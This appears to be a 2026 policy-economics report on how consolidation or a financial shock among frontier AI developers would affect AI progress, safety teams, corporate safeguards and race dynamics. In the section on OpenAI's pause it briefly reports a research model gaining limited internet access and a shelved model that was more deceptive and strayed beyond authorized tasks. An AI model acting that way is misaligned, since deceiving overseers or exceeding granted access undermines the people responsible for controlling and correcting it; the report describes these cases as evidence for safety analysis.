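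## Would fewer developers advance AI faster or slower?

If a shock left three frontier developers instead of six, each survivor might have more chips and researchers, but it would have fewer rivals. The extra resources would probably give AI a one-time gain of a few months. Weaker rivalry could slow progress every year after that. Absorbing a developer that had already fallen behind would therefore slow progress very little, while a merger between two leaders would probably slow it within a few years.

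### What would pooling compute gain?

Suppose two equal developers merge and keep all their chips. The combined developer has twice the compute that either had alone. The world's AI compute grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A developer growing at that rate would take about nine months to double its compute without a merger:

log 2 ÷ log 2.6 = 0.73 years

The developer gets this gain only once. Two years after the merger, it is still nine months ahead of where it would have been, assuming its compute keeps growing at the old rate.

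A doubling time of nine months is probably too long for a frontier developer, because the leaders' compute grows faster than the world's. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or doubled about every six months. The table applies both rates to some possible deals, using Epoch AI's estimates of compute use in December 2025.

| Deal | Buyer's compute grows | Gain at 2.6 times a year | Gain at 4 times a year |
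|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal developers merge | 2.0 times | 9 months | 6 months |
| Google buys Anthropic | 1.75 times | 7 months | 5 months |
| Anthropic buys xAI | 1.5 times | 5 months | 4 months |
| OpenAI buys xAI | 1.35 times | 4 months | 3 months |

A merger could add less research compute if the developer being bought uses most of its chips to serve customers. A developer that is short of money may already have cut research to keep its customers. If two developers have 100 units of compute each and both use half for research, merging doubles the buyer's research compute from 50 units to 100. If the developer being bought has only a fifth of its chips left for research, the buyer's research compute rises to 70 units, a gain equal to about four months of progress at the slower growth rate. The two companies' chips might also differ in design and location, which would make it hard to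 use them all in one large training run.

### How much work do developers duplicate?

A merged developer could train one new model instead of two, but this would save little. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If two equal developers each spent that share, canceling one run would free about 5 percent of their combined research compute, which is less than that compute grows in three weeks.

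Developers probably duplicate more work in experiments, because they rarely tell each other what failed. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, studied how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about the value of its secrets, a company that bought it would benefit from them immediately. Even without an acquisition, some secrets spread when researchers change jobs.

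Duplication also has a benefit, because nobody knows which research direction will work best. If each developer has a 30 percent chance of choosing the best one, the chance that at least one does so is 83 percent with five independent developers and 51 percent with two. A large developer could try several directions itself, but if its managers canceled a good one, there would be fewer other developers to pursue it.

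However, competition can push companies toward easy projects. *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023) describes a study of drug research during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which more competition led companies to choose less promising projects that they could finish sooner. An AI developer with fewer rivals might have more patience for ambitious research.

### Do companies innovate more when they have fewer rivals?

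The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that competition can discourage innovation by reducing the profits that reward a new invention and leaving companies with less money for research. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which cost about 40 percent less to run than its predecessor, and within hours OpenAI released cheaper models of its own. An economist quoted in *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) said this price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI. A developer that survived a financial shock and had fewer rivals could charge more and spend the extra money on training.

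A company that can pay for research may not want to. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that the profits from a monopolist's new product mostly replace profits it already earns. Suppose a monopolist earns a profit of $10 billion a year and a better model would raise this to $12 billion. A newcomer with no profits could earn $5 billion a year with the same model, so it has more to gain.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reversed this argument in 1982 by asking what happens if the newcomer innovates first. If that cuts the monopolist's profit to $4 billion a year, the monopolist has $8 billion a year at stake, more than the newcomer. A dominant AI developer would therefore keep innovating as long as it believed a rival was about to catch up.

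*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combined the two effects in one model. In it, companies with similar technology innovate to get ahead of each other, and more competition makes them try harder. Companies that are behind innovate less as competition increases, because it reduces what they would earn by catching up. The first effect is stronger when competition is low, so innovation rises as competition increases. At high levels of competition the second effect is stronger and innovation falls, so a graph of innovation against competition looks like an upside-down U.

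"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" measured competition among British companies by their profit margins, and innovation by their patents, weighted by later citations. Patenting increased as industry margins fell from about 13 percent to 5 percent, then decreased as margins approached zero. The pattern remained when the paper considered only changes in competition that came from government policy, such as the Thatcher-era privatizations.

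Later studies disagree about the curve. Aamir Hashmi found a negative relationship between competition and innovation in US data, while a Spanish study found a positive one. Juan Correa argued that the original result came from combining two periods. He found that competition and innovation rose together before 1982, when the United States set up a specialized patent appeals court, and had no relationship afterward. In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021), Griffith and Van Reenen think the curve has held up reasonably well, though Griffith co-wrote the original paper. They add that, on average, more competition has gone with more innovation.

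It is hard to say where AI falls on this curve. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of about 15 percent suggests weak competition, but OpenAI's losses suggest extremely strong competition. Both figures depend heavily on how much the companies choose to spend on research. Distinguishing leaders from laggards is more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar technology and respond quickly to each other, whereas xAI, which was further behind, has rented many of its chips to competitors.

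Debt could also affect how hard surviving developers try to innovate. In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues predicted that companies under pressure from debt may innovate more, especially where competition is weak. An indebted developer might keep improving its models even without a close rival, provided it could still pay for the compute.

### What happened to research after mergers?

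The best evidence comes from drug companies, whose projects and patents are easy to track. Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019), in *How mergers affect innovation*, compared European companies affected by mergers with similar companies that weren't. Within four years, patenting fell by more than 40 percent at the merged companies and by about 25 percent at their rivals. The rivals hadn't lost staff or reorganized their laboratories, so weaker competition is a likely reason their patenting fell. Stiebale and Szücs found that after mergers, rivals also invested less and raised their markups. Markups rose most in markets with few companies.

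Some buyers acquire a rival's project to end it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed more than 16,000 drug projects. Acquired projects were 23.4 percent less likely to continue in development when the buyer already had a competing drug or project than when it had none. The difference came mainly from markets with little competition. *Killer Acquisitions* estimates that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions were meant to eliminate a competitor.

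Frontier AI models overlap much more than most drugs do, because they all perform the same general tasks. A company that bought a rival would probably stop developing one of the two model families. That would slow AI less than ending a drug project slows medicine, since the researchers could apply what they had learned to the remaining models.

Researchers at an acquired developer would have to stay, though. *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) examined more than 500 drug company acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. An acquisition raised the chance that an inventor stopped patenting altogether by 7 to 17 percentage points. Over the next three years, inventors who moved to another company produced about 30 percent fewer patents, and those who stayed produced about 11 percent fewer. Inventors who worked with the buyer's staff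 had only small and temporary declines.

A merger could lose many researchers and still leave the buyer with more research capacity than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the speed of software progress:

speed ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If two equal developers merged and everyone stayed, the combined company would at first improve its software twice as fast as either had alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the inventors at acquired drug companies went to work for the buyer. If the combined company kept that share of the target's researchers and all of its compute, it would still improve its software about 50 percent faster than either had alone. The speedup would fade as ideas got harder to find. The researchers who left might also help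 a competitor.

Studies of other industries are less discouraging. Haucap and Stiebale conclude that mergers between competitors usually reduce innovation, but they cite a study by Jan Bena and Kai Li that found innovation gains across many industries, particularly when the two companies had similar technology. Mergers between suppliers and customers also tend to have better results than mergers between competitors. If this pattern holds for AI, a cloud company buying a developer would do less harm than one frontier developer buying another, unless the cloud company also had frontier models.

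Most of these studies also compare a merger with two healthy companies staying apart. Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that the drug projects were declining before their owners sold them. In a severe AI bust, the acquired company might have stopped frontier research anyway, so a takeover would destroy less competition. Extra profit may also be more useful when money is scarce. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a study of US price-fixing cartels whose members innovated more while the cartels operated, apparently because the higher profits paid for research.

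### How much of the 2026 pace came from rivalry?

OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days on average in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). Anthropic alone released one every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second.

Rivalry affected when developers released models. In the first week of September, Anthropic released new models on Tuesday, Meta and Google followed on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型* (2026) reports that a business professor told CNBC that developers were trying to show they were innovating at least as fast as everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said some of the rush was simply because everyone had come back from summer vacation.

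But a developer can't build a frontier model in a day to match a competitor's release. Altman said Astra had finished training some time before its release, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026). Many of the year's releases were also cheaper versions of existing models. The number of releases therefore reflects competition for customers more than how fast AI was improving.

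METR's estimate of Anthropic's internal progress is a better measure of speed. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR thought much of the acceleration came from using AI in research, and that it ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. Tadepalli argues that compute for experiments grew too, and that AI explains less than half of the acceleration.

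Neither explanation requires rivals, because a monopolist could use the same AI tools and buy the same chips. But it would have less reason to spend as much on them, so rivalry may have contributed by making developers willing to pay for faster research.

Rivalry also didn't keep the pace constant. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a pause at the frontier while the White House was planning to vet new models. Altman said OpenAI had slowed work on the models that would follow Astra to leave time for safety. The pause in releases ended within two weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within hours of each other, ten days after the heads of both companies had called for slower development.

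### Would two or three survivors compete as hard as five?

Three developers would probably advance AI as fast as a larger field, or nearly as fast. Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake studied the hard drive industry from 1996 to 2016 and estimated that incentives to innovate rise steeply with the first few competitors and then level off. In their estimates, losing a competitor never increased those incentives. Another hard drive study found that some companies innovated more after the industry shrank from five companies to three, while the results for others were mixed. AEI's example of hard drives therefore supports a field of three better than a field of two. The memory chip industry also kept improving its products with three main companies, though more slowly than before.

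Which developers survive matters as well as how many. Parekh called Anthropic and OpenAI "neck and neck" in November 2026. If xAI left the frontier, those two would still have almost as much reason to outdo each other. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged, the field would lose its closest rivalry even if four other developers remained.

Open-weight models would still put some pressure on the survivors. Even those small enough to run on a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. But a leader can stay a few months ahead of its followers while moving more slowly than it would against an equal. Two or three survivors could also agree on a slower pace more easily than a larger group could, which might be good for safety.

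A one-time gain from pooling compute could hide the slowdown from weaker rivalry for several years. Suppose a merger between equals moves AI forward by six months. That gain would last five years if the merger made progress 10 percent slower, but only two years if it made progress 25 percent slower. After that, AI would fall further behind each year. The drug studies suggest that a loss of 25 percent is possible when close competitors merge, although patents are a poor proxy for AI capability. Buying xAI would gain OpenAI only three or four months, but it would probably weaken rivalry so little that the gain could last much longer.

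## What would happen to safety teams and safety-focused developers?

A financial shock could damage safety work even at developers that kept scaling. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, study how to keep them under control and sometimes hold up a release, and little of this earns money. But most cuts to these teams since 2023 came when companies had plenty of cash, so a shortage would add to existing pressures. The legal structures that OpenAI and Anthropic use to protect their missions offer more protection against impatient shareholders than against creditors.

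### What would a developer save?

A developer short of money could cut safety staff, take back compute reserved for safety research, shorten testing before a release, or drop published commitments. Suppose it earns $50 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI, and a new model will raise that by 5 percent. Each week of testing delays about $48 million of sales. A hundred safety researchers at $1 million a year each cost $100 million a year, about the same as the sales delayed by two weeks of testing. If the developer also spends $20 billion a year on research compute and reserves 5 percent of it for safety, the reserve costs $1 billion a year.

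Taking back a safety team's compute would therefore save ten times as much as firing everyone on the team. It would also attract less attention than layoffs, because outsiders can't see how a company divides its chips. The researchers would keep their jobs but couldn't run large experiments.

### The record since 2023

| Date | Company | Change | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Eliminated its ethics and society team | Cutting 10,000 jobs, but investing billions in OpenAI |
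| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its Superalignment team | Investors eager to buy shares |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety documentation | Very profitable parent |
| October 2025 | Meta | Laid off product risk reviewers and automated much of their work | Raising its AI spending |
| By January 2026 | xAI | Lost three members of a small safety team | Had just raised $20 billion |
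| February 2026 | Anthropic | Weakened a pledge to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate | Had just raised $30 billion |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Merged safety with research and reportedly disbanded its preparedness team | Burning cash much faster than planned |

Only Microsoft's cut was clearly part of a drive to save money. The team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, and an earlier reorganization had already reduced it from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its AI rules. Cost wasn't the only reason for the cut, though. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that a Microsoft vice president had told the team that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly.

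The Superalignment team was supposed to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. In July 2023 OpenAI promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned that it had struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that OpenAI never delivered the promised share. OpenAI's compute then grew so quickly that a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been at most about 2 percent of the total by the end of 2025. The team went short because chips were scarce and other teams wanted them too, not because OpenAI couldn't afford the promised share. Teams would compete for scarce chips in the same way if lenders stopped funding data centers.

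The changes at Google, Meta and xAI had other causes. Google was racing to release a model, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking a promise about safety reporting. Meta thought software could do routine reviews, many of which concerned privacy rather than frontier AI. CNN reported that Elon Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

OpenAI's changes in 2026 are harder to classify. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company put safety and research under a new vice president. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes this as part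 of a restructuring. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The "streamlining" would save little money, because one small team costs almost nothing next to the $45 billion OpenAI expected to burn that year. Merging safety and research might even help if researchers then considered safety earlier. But it also makes the same executive responsible for speed and caution, and that executive would face a harder choice between them when money was short.

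In October, OpenAI defended its decision to fire safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust. The researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Neither side attributed the firings to the budget, but employees who fear for their jobs may be even less willing to object to a rushed release in a downturn, when other jobs are scarcer.

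At Anthropic, the change was to a promise rather than a team. Its leaders told TIME that it made little sense to bind themselves if competitors were pressing ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a similar position in the company's share-sale documents. He concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but won't slow frontier development on its own, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Competition caused the change to Anthropic's promise at a time when money was plentiful.

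### OpenAI's pause

The best evidence that a developer will accept delays for safety under financial pressure also comes from OpenAI. From September 20 to October 1, 2026, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Training of frontier models now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

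OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, by then the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

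OpenAI made both decisions during its difficult autumn funding round. Its revenue then stalled, so the missing model may have reduced its sales while investors were deciding what the company was worth. The decisions also suggest that the safety staff still had some power after the summer's reorganization.

However, OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the time. It could survive a delay of a few weeks, while a serious accident could have ruined its plans to go public. A developer with three months of cash would face a different choice, because a delay might bankrupt it sooner than an accident would.

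### Who would control Anthropic in a crisis?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), its directors must therefore balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors had a duty to sell, even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation would be freer to refuse, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. But they could also accept. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and shareholders losing money in a crash are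 unlikely to sue for more spending on safety.

Anthropic's second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must approve the fourth director's appointment or removal. Shareholders elect the other three, and the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of that vote through a special share. Gadinis points out that the trust can't make everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board. If management took compute away from a safety team, the trust's main remedy would be to replace directors, which is slow.

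Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The rules seem to have changed when Anthropic listed in November. In June 2026, Harvard's Jesse Fried said a supermajority of investors could end the trust, and called this a "kill switch" that would keep trustees from going too far (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The trust's own lawyers had described a similar safeguard, with a threshold that would rise over time, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). But loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's charter shortly before the listing and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

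Giving the override to founders and staff makes it harder for outside investors to abolish the trust. But employees hold shares too, and if those shares had lost most of their value and a hyperscaler offered a good price, staff might side with the buyer.

Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google have few votes in the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4 percent, in shares that carry no vote on general matters. Those shares generally gain votes if Amazon or Google sells them to an unrelated buyer, but even someone who bought every voting share on the market would have only 49.9 percent of the votes.

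Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and over what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. No evidence shows that they have used these rights to influence Anthropic's decisions. In a crisis, though, a supplier that could cut off chips wouldn't need a vote to influence those decisions.

The arrangement is also meant to outlast the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of them have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. The trust would then have more influence. Mowshowitz thinks its trustees are well suited to overseeing a company in general but less suited to AI safety.

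### Could OpenAI's foundation refuse a rescue?

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors, has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. Its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions, and OpenAI's investors have no equivalent of the kill switch that Anthropic's investors hold. The foundation could therefore reject a rescuer that wanted to skip safety tests. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people making that decision would also be responsible for keeping OpenAI in business.

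The foundation's predecessor has already lost one such fight. When the nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the reversal to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to employees OpenAI couldn't replace. In a crash, Microsoft might have more influence over OpenAI because other sources of money would be scarcer.

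OpenAI could also try to change the agreement it reached with state attorneys general in October 2025, which set its current structure. Fried told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if that structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. The attorneys general might feel they had to agree if the alternative was bankruptcy.

### What could a buyer or creditor undo?

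A buyer might promise to preserve a developer's safety commitments. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a similar promise that Unilever made when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever agreed that an independent board would protect the company's social mission. Nine of the board's eleven members chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't remove them, but it appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

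The arrangement between Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board worked for two decades, at least in public. The board said that in 2008 it had stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont. In 2021 the board decided to end sales by Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months. Unilever got around the board in 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, and it later spun off the business.

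Ben & Jerry's board had written legal powers and still lost to an owner that controlled the assets. A company that bought an AI developer could get around a safety board in much the same way. If the board refused to approve a model, the owner could move the developer's researchers and chips to another division and build the next model there. To prevent this, a safety board would need control over compute and releases as well as a right to object.

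| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider buys shares on the market | Founders and trust keep control | Foundation keeps control |
| A buyer offers to purchase the company | Directors can refuse a high price, but don't have to | Same, and the foundation can replace them |
| A rival hires the researchers | No protection | No protection |
| A court sells the assets in bankruptcy | Safeguards don't bind the buyer | Safeguards don't bind the buyer |

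An earlier version of *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* gave the trust five calendar days to intervene before the company sold stock with half or more of the votes. In a rescue negotiated over a weekend, trustees would have little time to study the buyer's safety record.

Bankruptcy would remove the most protection, because the court's main task is to repay creditors. It could approve a sale of a developer's models, and the buyer wouldn't inherit the old charter or safety policies. US bankruptcy law has a procedure for protecting customers' personal data, and the sale of Character.AI left out minors' accounts. The law has no similar procedure for a promise to test models before release. A regulator or a national security review could impose conditions on the buyer, but the seller's trust or foundation couldn't.

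### Safe Superintelligence and the donors

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, depends on investors because it plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligent system. Gioino reports that it also has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, so its commitment to safety rests largely on Sutskever. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Meta hired his cofounder and chief executive, Daniel Gross. If investors stopped funding the company, Sutskever would find it much harder to refuse another offer.

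Independent safety organizations don't have to sell models, but many of their donors own AI shares. The largest charitable funder in the field, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Another major donor, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed how quickly funding for AI safety can disappear. Its charitable Future Fund had committed about $160 million in grants, some of them for this work. The fund's whole staff resigned, and many recipients never got their money. FTX also owned a large stake in Anthropic, and sold it in bankruptcy to repay creditors.

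A crash might still leave more money for safety than the field has had before. Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected before the listing, 5 percent would be worth $75 billion. After a 60 percent fall, it would be worth $30 billion, and 1 percent of that would provide $300 million for safety research. But the fund isn't reserved for AI safety, and the shares can't pay salaries until someone sells them. Groups that evaluate Anthropic's models would also have a reason to worry about its share price if they depended on this money.

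### Would a bust help or discredit safety research?

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that after a bust people would dismiss warnings about advanced AI as marketing, donors and journalists would lose interest, and talented young people would avoid the field. It also predicts one benefit, which is that researchers would have more time to prepare. These predictions assume that a bust would prove today's language models aren't a path to human-level AI. A bust caused by too much debt would not prove that. The essay's claim that models were improving only slowly outside coding also now looks wrong.

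Leicht reaches a similar conclusion about safety policy without doubting the technology. AI policy experts earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected, so a crash would make them look wrong even if models kept improving. Policies against catastrophic risks would suffer most because they depend on politicians believing that AI will become extremely powerful. He advises keeping quiet until the conversation recovers. Developers could keep advancing while governments lost interest, which is the most worrying combination for safety.

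Safety advocates' influence would depend on what caused the shock. If lenders withdrew while customers kept buying, advocates could point to capable models in daily use and to incidents such as the one that led OpenAI to pause training. If customers left because the models had disappointed them, they would have a much harder time making their case. A crash could also leave AI companies with less money for lobbying, which might make regulation easier to pass for a while.

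The more hopeful argument is that a bust would free researchers to work on safety. Lower share prices would narrow the pay gap between developers and nonprofits, and cheaper chips would make experiments more affordable. But a commenter on the alignment essay expects surviving companies such as Google to be able to hire the researchers they want, and people usually look for more financially secure employers in a downturn. Nonprofits could compete only if their donors still had money. Hiring 500 researchers at $300,000 each would cost $150 million a year, excluding compute, and donors would have to commit it while their own shares were falling.

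## Would a field with fewer developers be safer?

Rivalry gives developers a reason to cut safety work, so losing some rivals could make the remaining developers more careful. Most formal models of AI races support this. But they also suggest that how far ahead the leader is can matter more than how many companies are behind it, and that losing one competitor would help much less than a binding limit on everyone's speed.

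### A simple model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the risk of disaster. The model uses these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than taking risks.
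- s is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0, a rival's success is as good as its own. At 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins.

Suppose μ and e are both 1, nobody knows how capable any team is, and two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5, because the AI works half the time, so the team gains 0.005. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by 0.01 if the team wins, and it wins half the time, so it loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

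With five teams at the same safety level, the gain is still 0.005, but each team wins only a fifth of the time, so the loss falls to 0.002. Every team therefore keeps cutting until safety reaches 0.2. The general formula, with safety capped at 1, is:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

In the model, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving enmity would reduce the risk as much as halving the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by the winner to share its profits, which would lower enmity. Google's stake in Anthropic might have a similar effect, because Google would gain something if Anthropic won.

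The next table gives the risk of disaster when e is 1, using the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50 percent | 80 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Only their own | 67 percent | 83 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Everyone's | 67 percent | 83 percent | 10 percent | 22 percent |

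More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### Does a close second matter more?

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends only on enmity and its lead over the second team:

s = lead ÷ e

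If e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, whether it has one rival or ten. If it chose a higher level, the second team could gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. Extra teams add risk only because they make a small lead more likely. When μ is 1, the average lead is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five.

AI developers know a lot about each other's released models, so this version probably fits them best. It suggests that losing any one developer in late 2026 would have changed little. If OpenAI had failed, for example, Google would still have been only about a month behind Anthropic, the leader. The lead would have widened to about three months only if OpenAI and Google had both dropped out. The next group of developers included China's Moonshot, which an American credit shock might not affect.

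Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how a company's lead can allow it to be cautious. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and two companies share a risk of disaster whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of that research. The leader may race to a certain distance beyond safety research, then pause until either the research or its rival catches up. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but this pacing is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, so having only two companies left wouldn't guarantee restraint. Pacing is also harder to sustain if companies can hide what their internal models can do.

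A shock that weakened a developer without removing it could make the race less safe, because a developer that falls behind may take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, reports an experiment in which people played a two-player race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players took more risks when they were behind.

### How much would losing one competitor help?

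*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of having fewer labs. It models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab divides its compute among research, safety and customers.

| Labs | Compute used for capability research | Length of period | Risk of catastrophe |
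|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five, racing | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |
| Three, racing | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Two, racing | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Three, with a common limit that adds at most 12 months | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
| Three, with the common limit that is best for the labs | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

Losing one of three labs reduces the risk by 22 percentage points. Delaying all three by a year reduces it slightly more. If just one lab slows down, even to 0.06 percent, the risk falls only to 57 percent, because its rivals keep racing.

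The comparisons are more useful than the percentages. The 75 percent risk with three labs is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is 25 percent, the best common limit reduces it to about 4 percent. Gan also assumes each lab has the same compute however many labs there are, but a takeover could give the buyer its rival's chips and let it move faster.

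A financial shock could cancel out some of the benefit by making the survivors less patient. Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a racing lab will accept it:

required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the required reduction is 10.6 percent a month with four labs and 8.3 percent with three. But if the shock also raised the discount rate to 12 percent a year, the required reduction with three labs would be 10.5 percent a month, almost the same as with four labs at the lower rate.

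Safety would also depend on the survivors' budgets. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same resources are split among more companies, less goes to safety and more to speed. Giving each company more money has a less predictable effect. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when there are few companies, more money can improve safety because they can afford both safety and speed. So if only two or three companies survived a shock and they were short of money, the field might lose some of the safety benefit of having fewer rivals.

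Competition among AI developers' customers may be good for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer whose business customers bear some of the costs when its AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for safer AI. More competition among these customers generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. A bust that wiped out thousands of AI startups could weaken that incentive, even if every frontier developer survived.

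### Other reasons to want fewer developers

A small group can reach and enforce an agreement more easily than a large one, which is why competition authorities worry about small groups. The economist George Stigler made a similar point about price-fixing in 1964, arguing that cheating is harder to detect in a larger group. Going from six developers to three would cut the number of pairs that have to trust each other from 15 to three.

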